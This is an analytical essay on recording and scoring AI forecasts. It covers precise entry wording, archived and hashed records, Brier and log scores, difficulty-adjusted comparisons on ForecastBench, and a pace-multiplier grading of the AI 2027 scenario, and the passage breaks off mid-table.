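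| Spending limit | Maximum cost per task | A success counts although nobody could afford to repeat it |
| Release | Whether an unreleased model counts | A private demonstration is a hit to some readers only |
| Verification | Who must run the test or confirm the score | The developer marks its own work |
| Fallback | What happens if the source disappears or the test changes | Nobody can resolve the entry, or the grader invents a rule |

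The exact set of problems in a test can affect how a forecast is scored. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks, but a trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* complained that OpenAI was reporting scores on only 477 of them. A model that solves 75% of those would score anywhere from about 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on the missing 23, and this market had a boundary at 75%. Binksmith and colleagues guarded against a changing test by fixing their Cybench question to the 40 hacking tasks in the original paper of August 2024. They also disclosed that OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, had access to all of its problems and solutions except for 50 held back. An entry about FrontierMath should specify whether it will be scored on the whole set or only on the held-back problems.

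The harness and spending fields matter because the same model's score on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, can vary greatly with the setup and budget. The SWE-bench market allows tools and other aids only if they give the model no unfair advantage over human engineers. It bars best-of-several scores like o3's and limits computing costs to the wages a person would earn for the same work. These rules are good, but they leave some decisions to the organisers. For example, if a model had seen some of the problems in training, the organisers would adjust or disqualify its score, and a trader can't know in advance how large the adjustment would be.

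Forecasters also need to decide whether unreleased models count. AI 2027 forecast when the leading company would "internally develop" an AI that outperforms its best engineers. That may be the right event to forecast if the danger begins inside the company, but outsiders might not learn of it until months afterward. The entry should specify whether the deadline applies to the achievement or to the news of it.

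Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* relied on the developers' press releases for verification. This made the market easy to resolve, but each company could choose the test conditions that suited it. A stricter rule would use an outside test result, and the developer's figure only if none appeared within, say, three months.

The fallback is the easiest field to forget. *AI and Its Consequences* gave an 85% probability that a leading AI system would exceed 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for the benchmark. If other developers also stop publishing scores on a test, the absence of a score above 90% may mean only that nobody tried, so an entry needs to specify whether a lack of published scores counts as a "no". Changes to companies can also complicate scoring. Binksmith and colleagues asked about the combined revenue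 of three AI developers, one of which, xAI, then acquired the social network X. They decided to estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone, which is sensible but requires a judgement that respondents had not expected.

Nobody will fill in all these fields for every forecast, so a ledger can publish default rules and have each entry list only the exceptions. A default might be that deadlines end at midnight UTC, or that only released models count.

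### The code forecast, rewritten

If someone had asked Amodei a few questions after his talk, the entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI writes at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's employees merge in some period of 30 consecutive days |
| Source | Amodei's own sentences, with a link to the transcript and an archived copy |
| Probability | A percentage from Amodei |
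| Deadline | The 30 days end by 23:59 UTC on 10 September 2025 |
| AI-written | A model produced the line and nobody rewrote it; people may give instructions, choose the design and review the result; autocomplete does not count |
| Exclusions | One-off scripts, copied libraries and data made for training models |
| Systems allowed | Any model, released or not, at any cost |
| Verification | Anthropic publishes the share and its method by 31 December 2025 |
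| Fallback | If Anthropic publishes nothing, a named grader decides on the best public evidence |

The entry omits the benchmark and harness fields because the claim concerns ordinary work. The autocomplete rule is based on a prediction by Mark Zuckerberg, who said that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's projects and that he did not mean autocomplete. The entry has a fallback because annulling the forecast would let a company escape a miss by keeping quiet. Redwood Research suggests verifying the claim with a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, because Anthropic has more safeguards against false claims there than in an interview.

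This entry would have been a clear miss by Redwood's estimate of about 50%. A second entry could apply the same wording to Google, so that nobody could defend an industry-wide forecast with figures from one unusual company.

### When an outsider supplies the wording

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is an unusually careful example of how someone keeping a ledger can supply the parts of a forecast that a public figure left out. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast includes a date range and a level of ability, but no test that a system could pass or fail.

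Redwood's author started from Amodei's longer descriptions, which include millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asked what such systems could automate. He (the post is in the first person) settled on three tests:

- AI can do AI research with essentially no human help, at least about as fast as people would advance it.
- In most relevant scientific fields, AI can do nearly all the research work at any given company or laboratory that people could do remotely.
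- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The second and third tests can be met even if there isn't enough computing power to replace everyone at once. If AI systems obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, he will consider the forecast clearly false.

This is far easier to check than a comparison with Nobel laureates, but it identifies only the most obvious failure. If AI could run its own research but could not do most office jobs, the forecast would not be clearly false, and Redwood has no rule for calling it true. Employees of AI companies are also best placed to judge the first test, and outsiders may have to wait if a company keeps its best systems private.

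The greater danger is that the outsider tests something the forecaster never claimed. Redwood's author acknowledges this risk and invites correction if he has misread Anthropic. He also had to guess Anthropic's probability. He read some of its statements as implying more than 50% and others as implying only a substantial chance, so he assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. He then sketched the progress Anthropic might expect along the way, mostly by compressing the AI 2027 timeline. One milestone in his sketch was engineers working almost three times as fast by June 2026. If a ledger recorded that milestone as Anthropic's forecast and marked it missed, Anthropic could fairly reply that it had never made that forecast.

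A guessed probability can also change how much credit a forecaster gets. For the code forecast, Redwood's author assumed that "three to six months" implied about a 65% chance within six months, and estimated that he would have won a little over one bit (the unit of credit in the olympiad bet) from Amodei. That implies the author would have put the chance of failure at roughly 70%. If Amodei had meant 50%, the gain would shrink to about half a bit, and if he had meant 90%, it would grow to nearly three bits.

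When someone other than the forecaster rewords a forecast so that it can be scored, the ledger should keep the original quotation and the rewording in separate fields and name the rewording's author. It should also send the rewording to the forecaster before the deadline and publish any reply. If the forecaster doesn't reply, the grade applies only to the rewording, and the ledger should not present it as a verdict on the forecaster.

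### Proving when an entry was written

Good wording doesn't help if someone can change it later. The simplest protection is a dated copy held by someone else, such as the Internet Archive. AI Forecast Ledger links to archived copies of its evidence as well as to the original pages.

Sources can change without notice. In October 2025, people were betting on whether two older Claude models would become unavailable on 22 October, the date in Anthropic's documentation. According to Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 retired on newly postponed date*, Anthropic changed the date to 29 October a day or two before the 22nd, without announcing it. The first market resolved to no, and a second, with the new date, resolved to yes. Without a record of the earlier page, a newcomer might think the first traders had misread the date.

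The ledger's pages need an append-only history, in which the keeper can add lines but never alter or delete them. AI Forecast Ledger includes a short history under its entries. The history for Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast shows that the keeper withdrew the forecast's grade a day after adding the entry, pending a stricter review, and graded it again a week later. But if the keeper removes an entry, its history can disappear too, so a ledger also needs a separate log of additions and removals.

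Forecasters who want to keep an entry secret for a while can first publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that share one. If a forecaster publishes the hash in March and the text in December, anyone can recompute the hash from the text. If the two hashes match, the text existed in March and has not changed since.

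The forecaster should add a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. Otherwise a reader who knows the question could hash the sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI forecasters that uses a method called commit-and-reveal. Each participant hashes its probabilities for a set of questions together with a 32-byte salt, and submits the hash before a deadline. After the deadline it reveals the probabilities and the salt, and a program on a public blockchain checks that they match the hash. Participants therefore can't copy one another, and the organisers can't quietly alter a forecast.

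A matching hash doesn't show how many other forecasts the same person sealed. Someone could seal "yes" and "no" separately and reveal only the right one. With eight yes-or-no questions, 256 sealed sheets cover every possible combination, so one of them will be entirely correct. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that their records can't be selectively reported. This seems right for any single account, but anyone with a blockchain address can register, so one person could run many accounts and advertise only the best.

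To prevent this, a ledger has to tie forecasts to people. It can allow one account per verified person, number every sealed entry, and require each person to reveal all their entries by a date fixed in advance, preferably before the outcome is known. Any entry still sealed after that date should count as a miss.

Most AI forecasts don't need sealing. A public post with an archived copy proves the date just as well and lets readers point out unclear wording while it can still be fixed. Sealing makes sense when rivals could copy the forecast, or when publishing it would reveal confidential information or affect the outcome.

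### Changing a forecast

When a forecaster updates a probability, the new figure goes on a new line of the ledger, with the date and the reason, and the original stays in place. If someone gives 85% in January and lowers it to 60% in May, the scoring rule determines how much each figure counts.

A change of wording needs more care, because it can turn one claim into another. The Manifold page for the olympiad bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, has a dated list of edits. On 25 July 2024, someone changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025" for clarity. An earlier note had already confirmed that the 2025 contest counted, so the edit only made the title match the rules. Without that note, the edit would have added a contest to a question people had already bet on. An edit that could change the outcome should create a new entry. The old entry should keep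 its own deadline and grade, and the two should link to each other.

The same rule applies when a forecaster repeats a failed claim with a later date. According to Fortune, Amodei predicted in January 2026 that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering work. That claim is different and more demanding, so it needs its own entry with a January 2027 deadline, and the earlier entry keeps its September 2025 deadline.

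## Counting hits and scoring probabilities

Once the forecasts in a ledger have been resolved, its keepers can count how many came true or score how close the stated probabilities were to the outcomes. Counting works even for forecasts without probabilities, but it gives the same credit for predicting an unlikely event as for predicting a likely one. Scoring rules use the probabilities, so a forecast that counts as a hit can still score poorly.

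### The State of AI Report's tally

By its 2026 edition, State of AI Report had graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It was right 48% of the time if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial earns half credit. The report grades a forecast as partial if it pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible.

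The treatment of partials hardly matters in some years and matters a great deal in others:

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | Rate, partials count 0 | Rate, partials count ½ | Rate, partials count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
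| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 forecasts score 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether partials earn no credit, half credit or full credit. They are by far the worst set with no credit for partials, but tie with the two previous sets with full credit. One of the five partials was a forecast that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, though it worked through lawsuits and funding pressure, and the authors found no matching Supreme Court ruling. Half credit seems generous here, because the ruling was harder to predict than the order.

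Some full hits are also scored generously. In 2021, State of AI Report predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counts this as a hit because a Google model "almost matched" the score, with 89.53% against 90.88%. Under the report's own definition, coming close to a threshold without crossing it earns only a partial, and the Google model also missed the parameter target, with about a fifth of the leading model's parameters. Another hit was a forecast about a large AI company obtaining a chip maker. According to the scorecard's note, the 2024 edition broadened this forecast to "acquires or builds", despite the rule against editing. If both hits became partials, the strict rate would fall from 48% to 45%.

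The authors also compared topics, using the forecasts from 2018 to 2024. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, industry scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. They concluded that they were better at predicting technology and the people who build it than at predicting dealmakers and governments. This is plausible but rests on very few forecasts. Geopolitics and investment had four each, so turning one miss into a hit would have lifted either topic to 63%, level with research. The six policy forecasts, which also concern governments, scored 67%.

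Many of the misses were forecasts that came true late. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In other misses, the authors were right about the trend but wrong about the company, as when they forecast that Apple's research would drive interest in AI that runs on personal devices. They are right to defend their one-year deadline, but a hit rate doesn't distinguish a forecast that comes true late from one that never does.

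### Why a coin flip is the wrong comparison

The forecasters argue that their 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared to a coin toss, because most of their forecasts concern events that rarely happen in any given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They add that someone could score well by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen, but those forecasts would be uninformative.

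They are right to reject the coin flip as a baseline. A forecaster who is right half the time about events with a one-in-ten chance has remarkable skill, while one who is right only half the time about near-certainties has none. But they also made forecasts that little would change. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the highest figure they later cited was Waymo's 1.45 million. In 2024 they predicted that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in its position. Both were hits. A fair comparison would need a baseline probability for each forecast, written down at the time of the forecast.

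The authors' probabilities are missing too, so nobody can tell whether 33 hits was more or fewer than they expected. They expected about 55 hits and were badly overconfident if they gave each forecast an 80% chance, but expected only about 17 and were far too cautious if they gave each one 25%. The tally also gives equal weight to "AGI 2027" and a forecast about card companies' dispute rules, though the authors presumably don't consider them equally likely.

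### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a ledger reports the average over its entries.

The square gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore:

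q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so reporting anything other than the true belief worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

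Simpler measures lack this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, consider using the distance between p and y as the score. The expected score is then q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes 70% expects to do better by reporting 100% (0.30) than by reporting 70% (0.42). Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against using it as a main measure because it does not reward honest probabilities.

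Even experts can accidentally design a score that isn't strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), because readers find a scale from 0 to 100 easier to understand. Perfect foresight scores 100 and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. They described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that for a single question it only measures the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a strictly proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake but said it did not affect its rankings, since the index puts forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

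Even with a proper rule, honesty gives the best expected score but not always the best chance of coming first. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that one side will win and answers 95% or 5% to match, scoring 0.0025 if that side wins and 0.90 if it loses. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.45, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. Forecasters may be tempted to gamble in the same way on AI questions because so many of them depend on how fast models improve. A ledger that ranks people should therefore compare them over several separate periods.

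### Confident errors and the log score

The main alternative is the log score:

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are again better, although some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the scale. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a forecast of 50% scores one bit whatever the outcome. Honest reporting minimizes the expected log score too. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

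| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 9.97 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.19, but their log score is three times as bad. If the ledger covers rare and serious events, the log score seems closer to what readers care about, since someone who prepared for a one-in-ten risk would have been much better off than someone who prepared for a one-in-a-thousand risk.

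The Brier score also gives little credit for skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the 5% events but no special insight into the others averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the 5% events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events averages about 0.1, a better result, since lower scores are better. Perfect foresight on a 5% event improves the Brier score 19% as much as perfect foresight on a 50% event, and the log score 29% as much.

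The drawback of the log score is that one mistake can outweigh the rest of a record. A single forecast of 0% on an event that happens makes the average infinite. The mistake may be the grader's. If graders get 2% of outcomes wrong, they will mark an event that was certain to happen as "no" 2% of the time, so the best forecast for it is 98%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when software with a search tool decides the outcomes. Forecasters often protect themselves by keeping their forecasts away from 0% and 100%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research and contest results from Metaculus, reports that capping forecasts was the practice that best separated the stronger winners from the weaker ones in a survey of forecasting bots.

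A ledger can publish both a hit count and a probability score, since they use the same data. If the two measures rank two forecasters differently, the cause is probably one or two very confident errors, which readers can look up.

### The Olympiad bet, scored three ways

The Olympiad bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano produces three verdicts that seem to contradict one another. The table compares their scores with those of a 50% forecast, both for the gold medal result and for the outcome that did not occur.

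| Measure and outcome | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) | Coin flip (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, gold (what happened) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, no gold | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Log score, gold (what happened) | 2.64 bits | 3.64 bits | 1 bit |
| Log score, no gold | 0.25 bits | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |

AI Forecast Ledger gave Yudkowsky a "Hit" based only on whether an AI reached the gold-medal cutoff. If none had, the ledger would have marked him wrong under the same rule, even though his Brier score would have been an excellent 0.03.

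Both men's Brier scores are still far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets, because both thought gold unlikely and it happened. This doesn't mean they should have said 50%. If the true chance was 16%, a forecaster who always says 16% about such events will average 0.13, well below 0.25.

Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so it also favours him by two to one. On the log score, that is a difference of one bit, the credit Christiano had promised in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

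The three verdicts are compatible because they measure different things. The "Hit" records whether the event happened, the Brier scores show how far each man's probability was from the outcome, and the ratio shows which man the outcome supports.

The bet also shows why a ledger needs an exact probability. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which nobody can score. Christiano publicly suggested that he name a higher figure if he held one, since a win would then earn him more credit. At 30%, a number another reader posted, a win would have earned him 1.9 bits against Christiano. Yudkowsky's one bit is also a large gain from a single bet. If 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits per bet of this kind, or one bit in about twenty bets.

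### Skill against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 could be poor on easy questions and superb on hard ones. A skill score compares it with the score of a baseline on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ baseline's average Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, uses a baseline of someone who always says 50%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had an average Brier score of 0.081, which is a skill of 0.68. The AI model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, a skill of 0.60.

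The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster's skill score is positive or negative. When Yudkowsky and Christiano first argued, Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge, a stricter version of the event, at about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky's skill score is 0.17 against that baseline, −0.96 against the early Manifold price of 40%, and −1.82 against a coin flip. A ledger should therefore name its baseline before the outcome is known, and preferably record the baseline's probability in each entry.

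The forecaster's and baseline's scores should each be averaged across entries before one is divided by the other. If a baseline gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen and the forecaster gives it 3%, the forecaster's skill on that entry alone is −8, although both forecasts were very good. A few such entries would dominate an average of separate skill scores. Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's, instead of dividing, also avoids this problem.

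### Forecasts that change

Yudkowsky and Christiano fixed their numbers in 2022, but many ledgers let forecasters update theirs. An entry might stay open for eight months, with the forecaster saying 85% for the first four and 60% for the last four. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecast scores 0.72 and the last 0.36. A ledger that scores each day separately and averages the scores would give 0.54.

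Scoring only the last forecast mostly rewards people for keeping up with the news, since it is easy to be right the evening before a deadline. Scoring only the first gives them no reason to update. The daily average rewards both early accuracy and prompt correction. To reward foresight more, a ledger can give early days more weight. If the weight falls steadily from its maximum on the first day to zero on the last, the example's score is 0.63.

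Daily averages need two safeguards. The first deals with people who join late, when the answer is easier to guess. The ledger can fill their missing days with the baseline's forecast, so they gain nothing from those days.

Averaging a forecaster's error only over the days an entry was open can reward overstating the chance of events that can happen early, as most AI milestones can. Suppose an entry runs for a year, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will pass a test in the first month and no chance after that. The first month makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only a twelfth of it if the event doesn't, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming 84% in the first month. Dividing the total daily error by the entry's planned length, with zero error for every day after the event, makes 30% the best answer again.

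### Forecasters who answer different questions

Two forecasters may have different Brier scores only because they answered different questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores among the AI systems he compared. The safest remedy is to compare forecasters only on the questions both answered, as Murphy did, but a public ledger may contain few or no such questions.

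When forecasters answer different questions, a scorer can adjust for difficulty by estimating how hard each question was and subtracting that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score. Suppose Ana averages 0.05 on questions where the market price scored 0.04 on average, and Ben averages 0.20 on questions where the market price scored 0.22. Ana has the better raw score, but Ben ranks higher after the adjustment because he did slightly better than the market and she did slightly worse.

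ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, uses this method for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It measures their difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The other half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and have no market, so it fits a statistical model in which every score is the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. The model can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions if a chain of other forecasters links them through shared questions.

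Such chains of comparison can be long. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had answered theirs in July 2024, before the model's release. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head". It sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

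The method still seems much better than raw scores. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026) reports a test by the institute on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Rankings by difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked real questions and found that subtracting the market's error is not entirely fair, because the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. Someone who answers mostly hard questions could therefore gain an advantage, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly changed their result.

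### What copying the market price earns

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, so a system can do well by submitting that price unchanged. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact market price.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had, for the first time, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The post treats these questions as especially important because they often call for judgement about novel events. It also cautions that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. The company Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems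 were competing with a snapshot of human forecasts from 2024.

Dominus asked how both compared with the price they had seen. On 11 August 2026, someone who had simply submitted that price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
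| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models scored barely better than a coin flip without the market price and respectably with it, but they would have scored higher by copying the price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. Most of the apparent skill on these questions could therefore have come from the market, though a forecast that resembles the price doesn't prove that anyone copied it. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

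Dominus also ran a statistical test on 527 entries with enough settled questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were "handed", which overstates the result. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate, so a forecaster who copied the handed price exactly would still tend to score slightly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the newer price when tested individually. Dominus considers the individual tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis, and the results are reasonable evidence that both added information to the price.

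Murphy's results are similar. On 200 market questions, a baseline that copied the market price scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. Murphy's own system scored 83.8, but with so few questions the difference could easily be luck. The AI systems Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B each answered half of the questions and scored slightly below the baseline on that half. These scores are higher than those in the table because they come from different questions and are not adjusted for difficulty.

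The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its settled market questions to each adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by 37%. The difference between the superforecasters' Brier score and the market's stayed at −0.017, so it is the better number to quote.

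A ledger of AI forecasts should record the prediction-market price beside each entry on the day the forecaster makes it, and publish the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the market's. Matching the market's score is respectable if the market is large and well informed, but readers could have got equally accurate forecasts from the market.

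## Scoring forecasts of quantities and of pace

Many AI forecasts name a quantity and a date. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. A grader who allows only hits and misses would mark this a miss, as they would if the score had been 84.9% or 40%. The same grader would have given a hit to a forecast of "at least 60%", even though 60% is further than 85% from the actual score.

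### Measuring the distance

The simplest alternative is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which here is 10.5 percentage points. It requires only one number, but it ignores how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 85%, but one considers every score from 80% to 90% equally likely and the other every score from 70% to 100%. Their absolute errors are identical, although only the second forecaster's range included the outcome.

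Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's stated ranges that contain the outcome. If the forecaster gives 80% ranges, about four in five should contain the outcome. A forecaster scored only on coverage can easily game the score by giving a range of 0% to 100% four times and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, removes this trick. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, so the median is the 50% quantile. If the forecaster gives the value q for the quantile at level τ, and the outcome is y, then:

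loss = τ(y − q) if y is at least q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

For the 10% quantile, each point by which the outcome falls below the forecast q adds nine times as much to the loss as each point above it. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by naming the value they believe has a 10% chance of being too high. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution. For every threshold x, it takes the probability F(x) that the forecaster gave to a result at or below x, and compares it with 1 if the result was at or below x and 0 if it was not:

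CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower is better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

| Measure, for a result of 74.5% | First forecaster (80% to 90%) | Second forecaster (70% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|
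| Absolute error of the median | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Middle 80% of the forecast | 81% to 89%, missed | 73% to 97%, contained the result |
| Pinball loss, 10% quantile | 5.85 | 0.15 |
| Pinball loss, median | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | 1.45 | 2.25 |
| CRPS | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| CRPS if the result had been 84% | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The second forecaster does better on the actual result but would have done worse than the first if the score had reached 84%, because a wide range helps only when the outcome is surprising.

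### From errors to a pace

AI 2027 gave a single number for the benchmark, so only the absolute error applies to that forecast. But errors in percentage points, dollars and hours can't be averaged, and the aim was to get one figure for stretching or compressing the rest of the scenario's timetable.

The AI Futures Project turned each numerical prediction into a pace multiplier, which is observed progress divided by forecast progress. A value of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The cutoff for observed progress was the end of 2025.

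On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario started from 72% and expected a gain of 13 points by mid-year. The actual gain was 2.5 points, which gives a multiplier of 0.19 if progress is measured in points gained. When a forecast covers only a few months, small changes in the scores can change the multiplier a lot. One more point on the benchmark would have raised it to 0.27, and if the starting score had really been 70%, it would have been 0.30. The direction of the miss is clearer than its size, since the best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the 85% forecast for mid-year.

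Comparing times is more natural for a company's value. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of the scenario's two or three, so the multiplier is between a third and a half. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, later put it at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

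OpenAI's annualized revenue did better, reaching about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. In a comment, Lifland puts the average for revenue and valuation at 80%, which implies a multiplier of about 1.16 for revenue if the average includes only those two figures.

Valuations can jump from one funding round to the next, so a multiplier based on them may not last. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. He relied on private share sales and news reports of a funding round. A reader who trusted only official figures valued OpenAI at $852 billion and did not expect any AI company to reach $1 trillion before the end of June.

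The computing forecasts were mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group called its uncertainty on this point extremely wide because companies disclose so little about training.

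### How the average moves the headline

The published headline figure was that progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It came from combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Predictions about computing account for most of the difference. They make up seven of the 15 individual predictions, so a simple average gives them nearly half the weight. The overall mean was 0.75, so if those seven had averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged 0.53. The authors preferred the category figures because they see computing power as less central. They are mainly uncertain about how capable a model will be for a given amount of computing, and they can observe capabilities directly.

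That is a good reason, and it led them to choose the headline less flattering to their own scenario. But weighting categories equally is also a choice, because a forecaster who split benchmarks and coding ability into two categories would give them more influence than one who combined them. The fairest procedure would be to publish the categories and weights with the forecast, before anyone knows which categories will do well.

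The choice matters because the authors extrapolate from it. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table stretches the time between April 2025 and January 2027 by each multiplier to show when that progression would begin.

| Summary | Pace multiplier | Start of the process |
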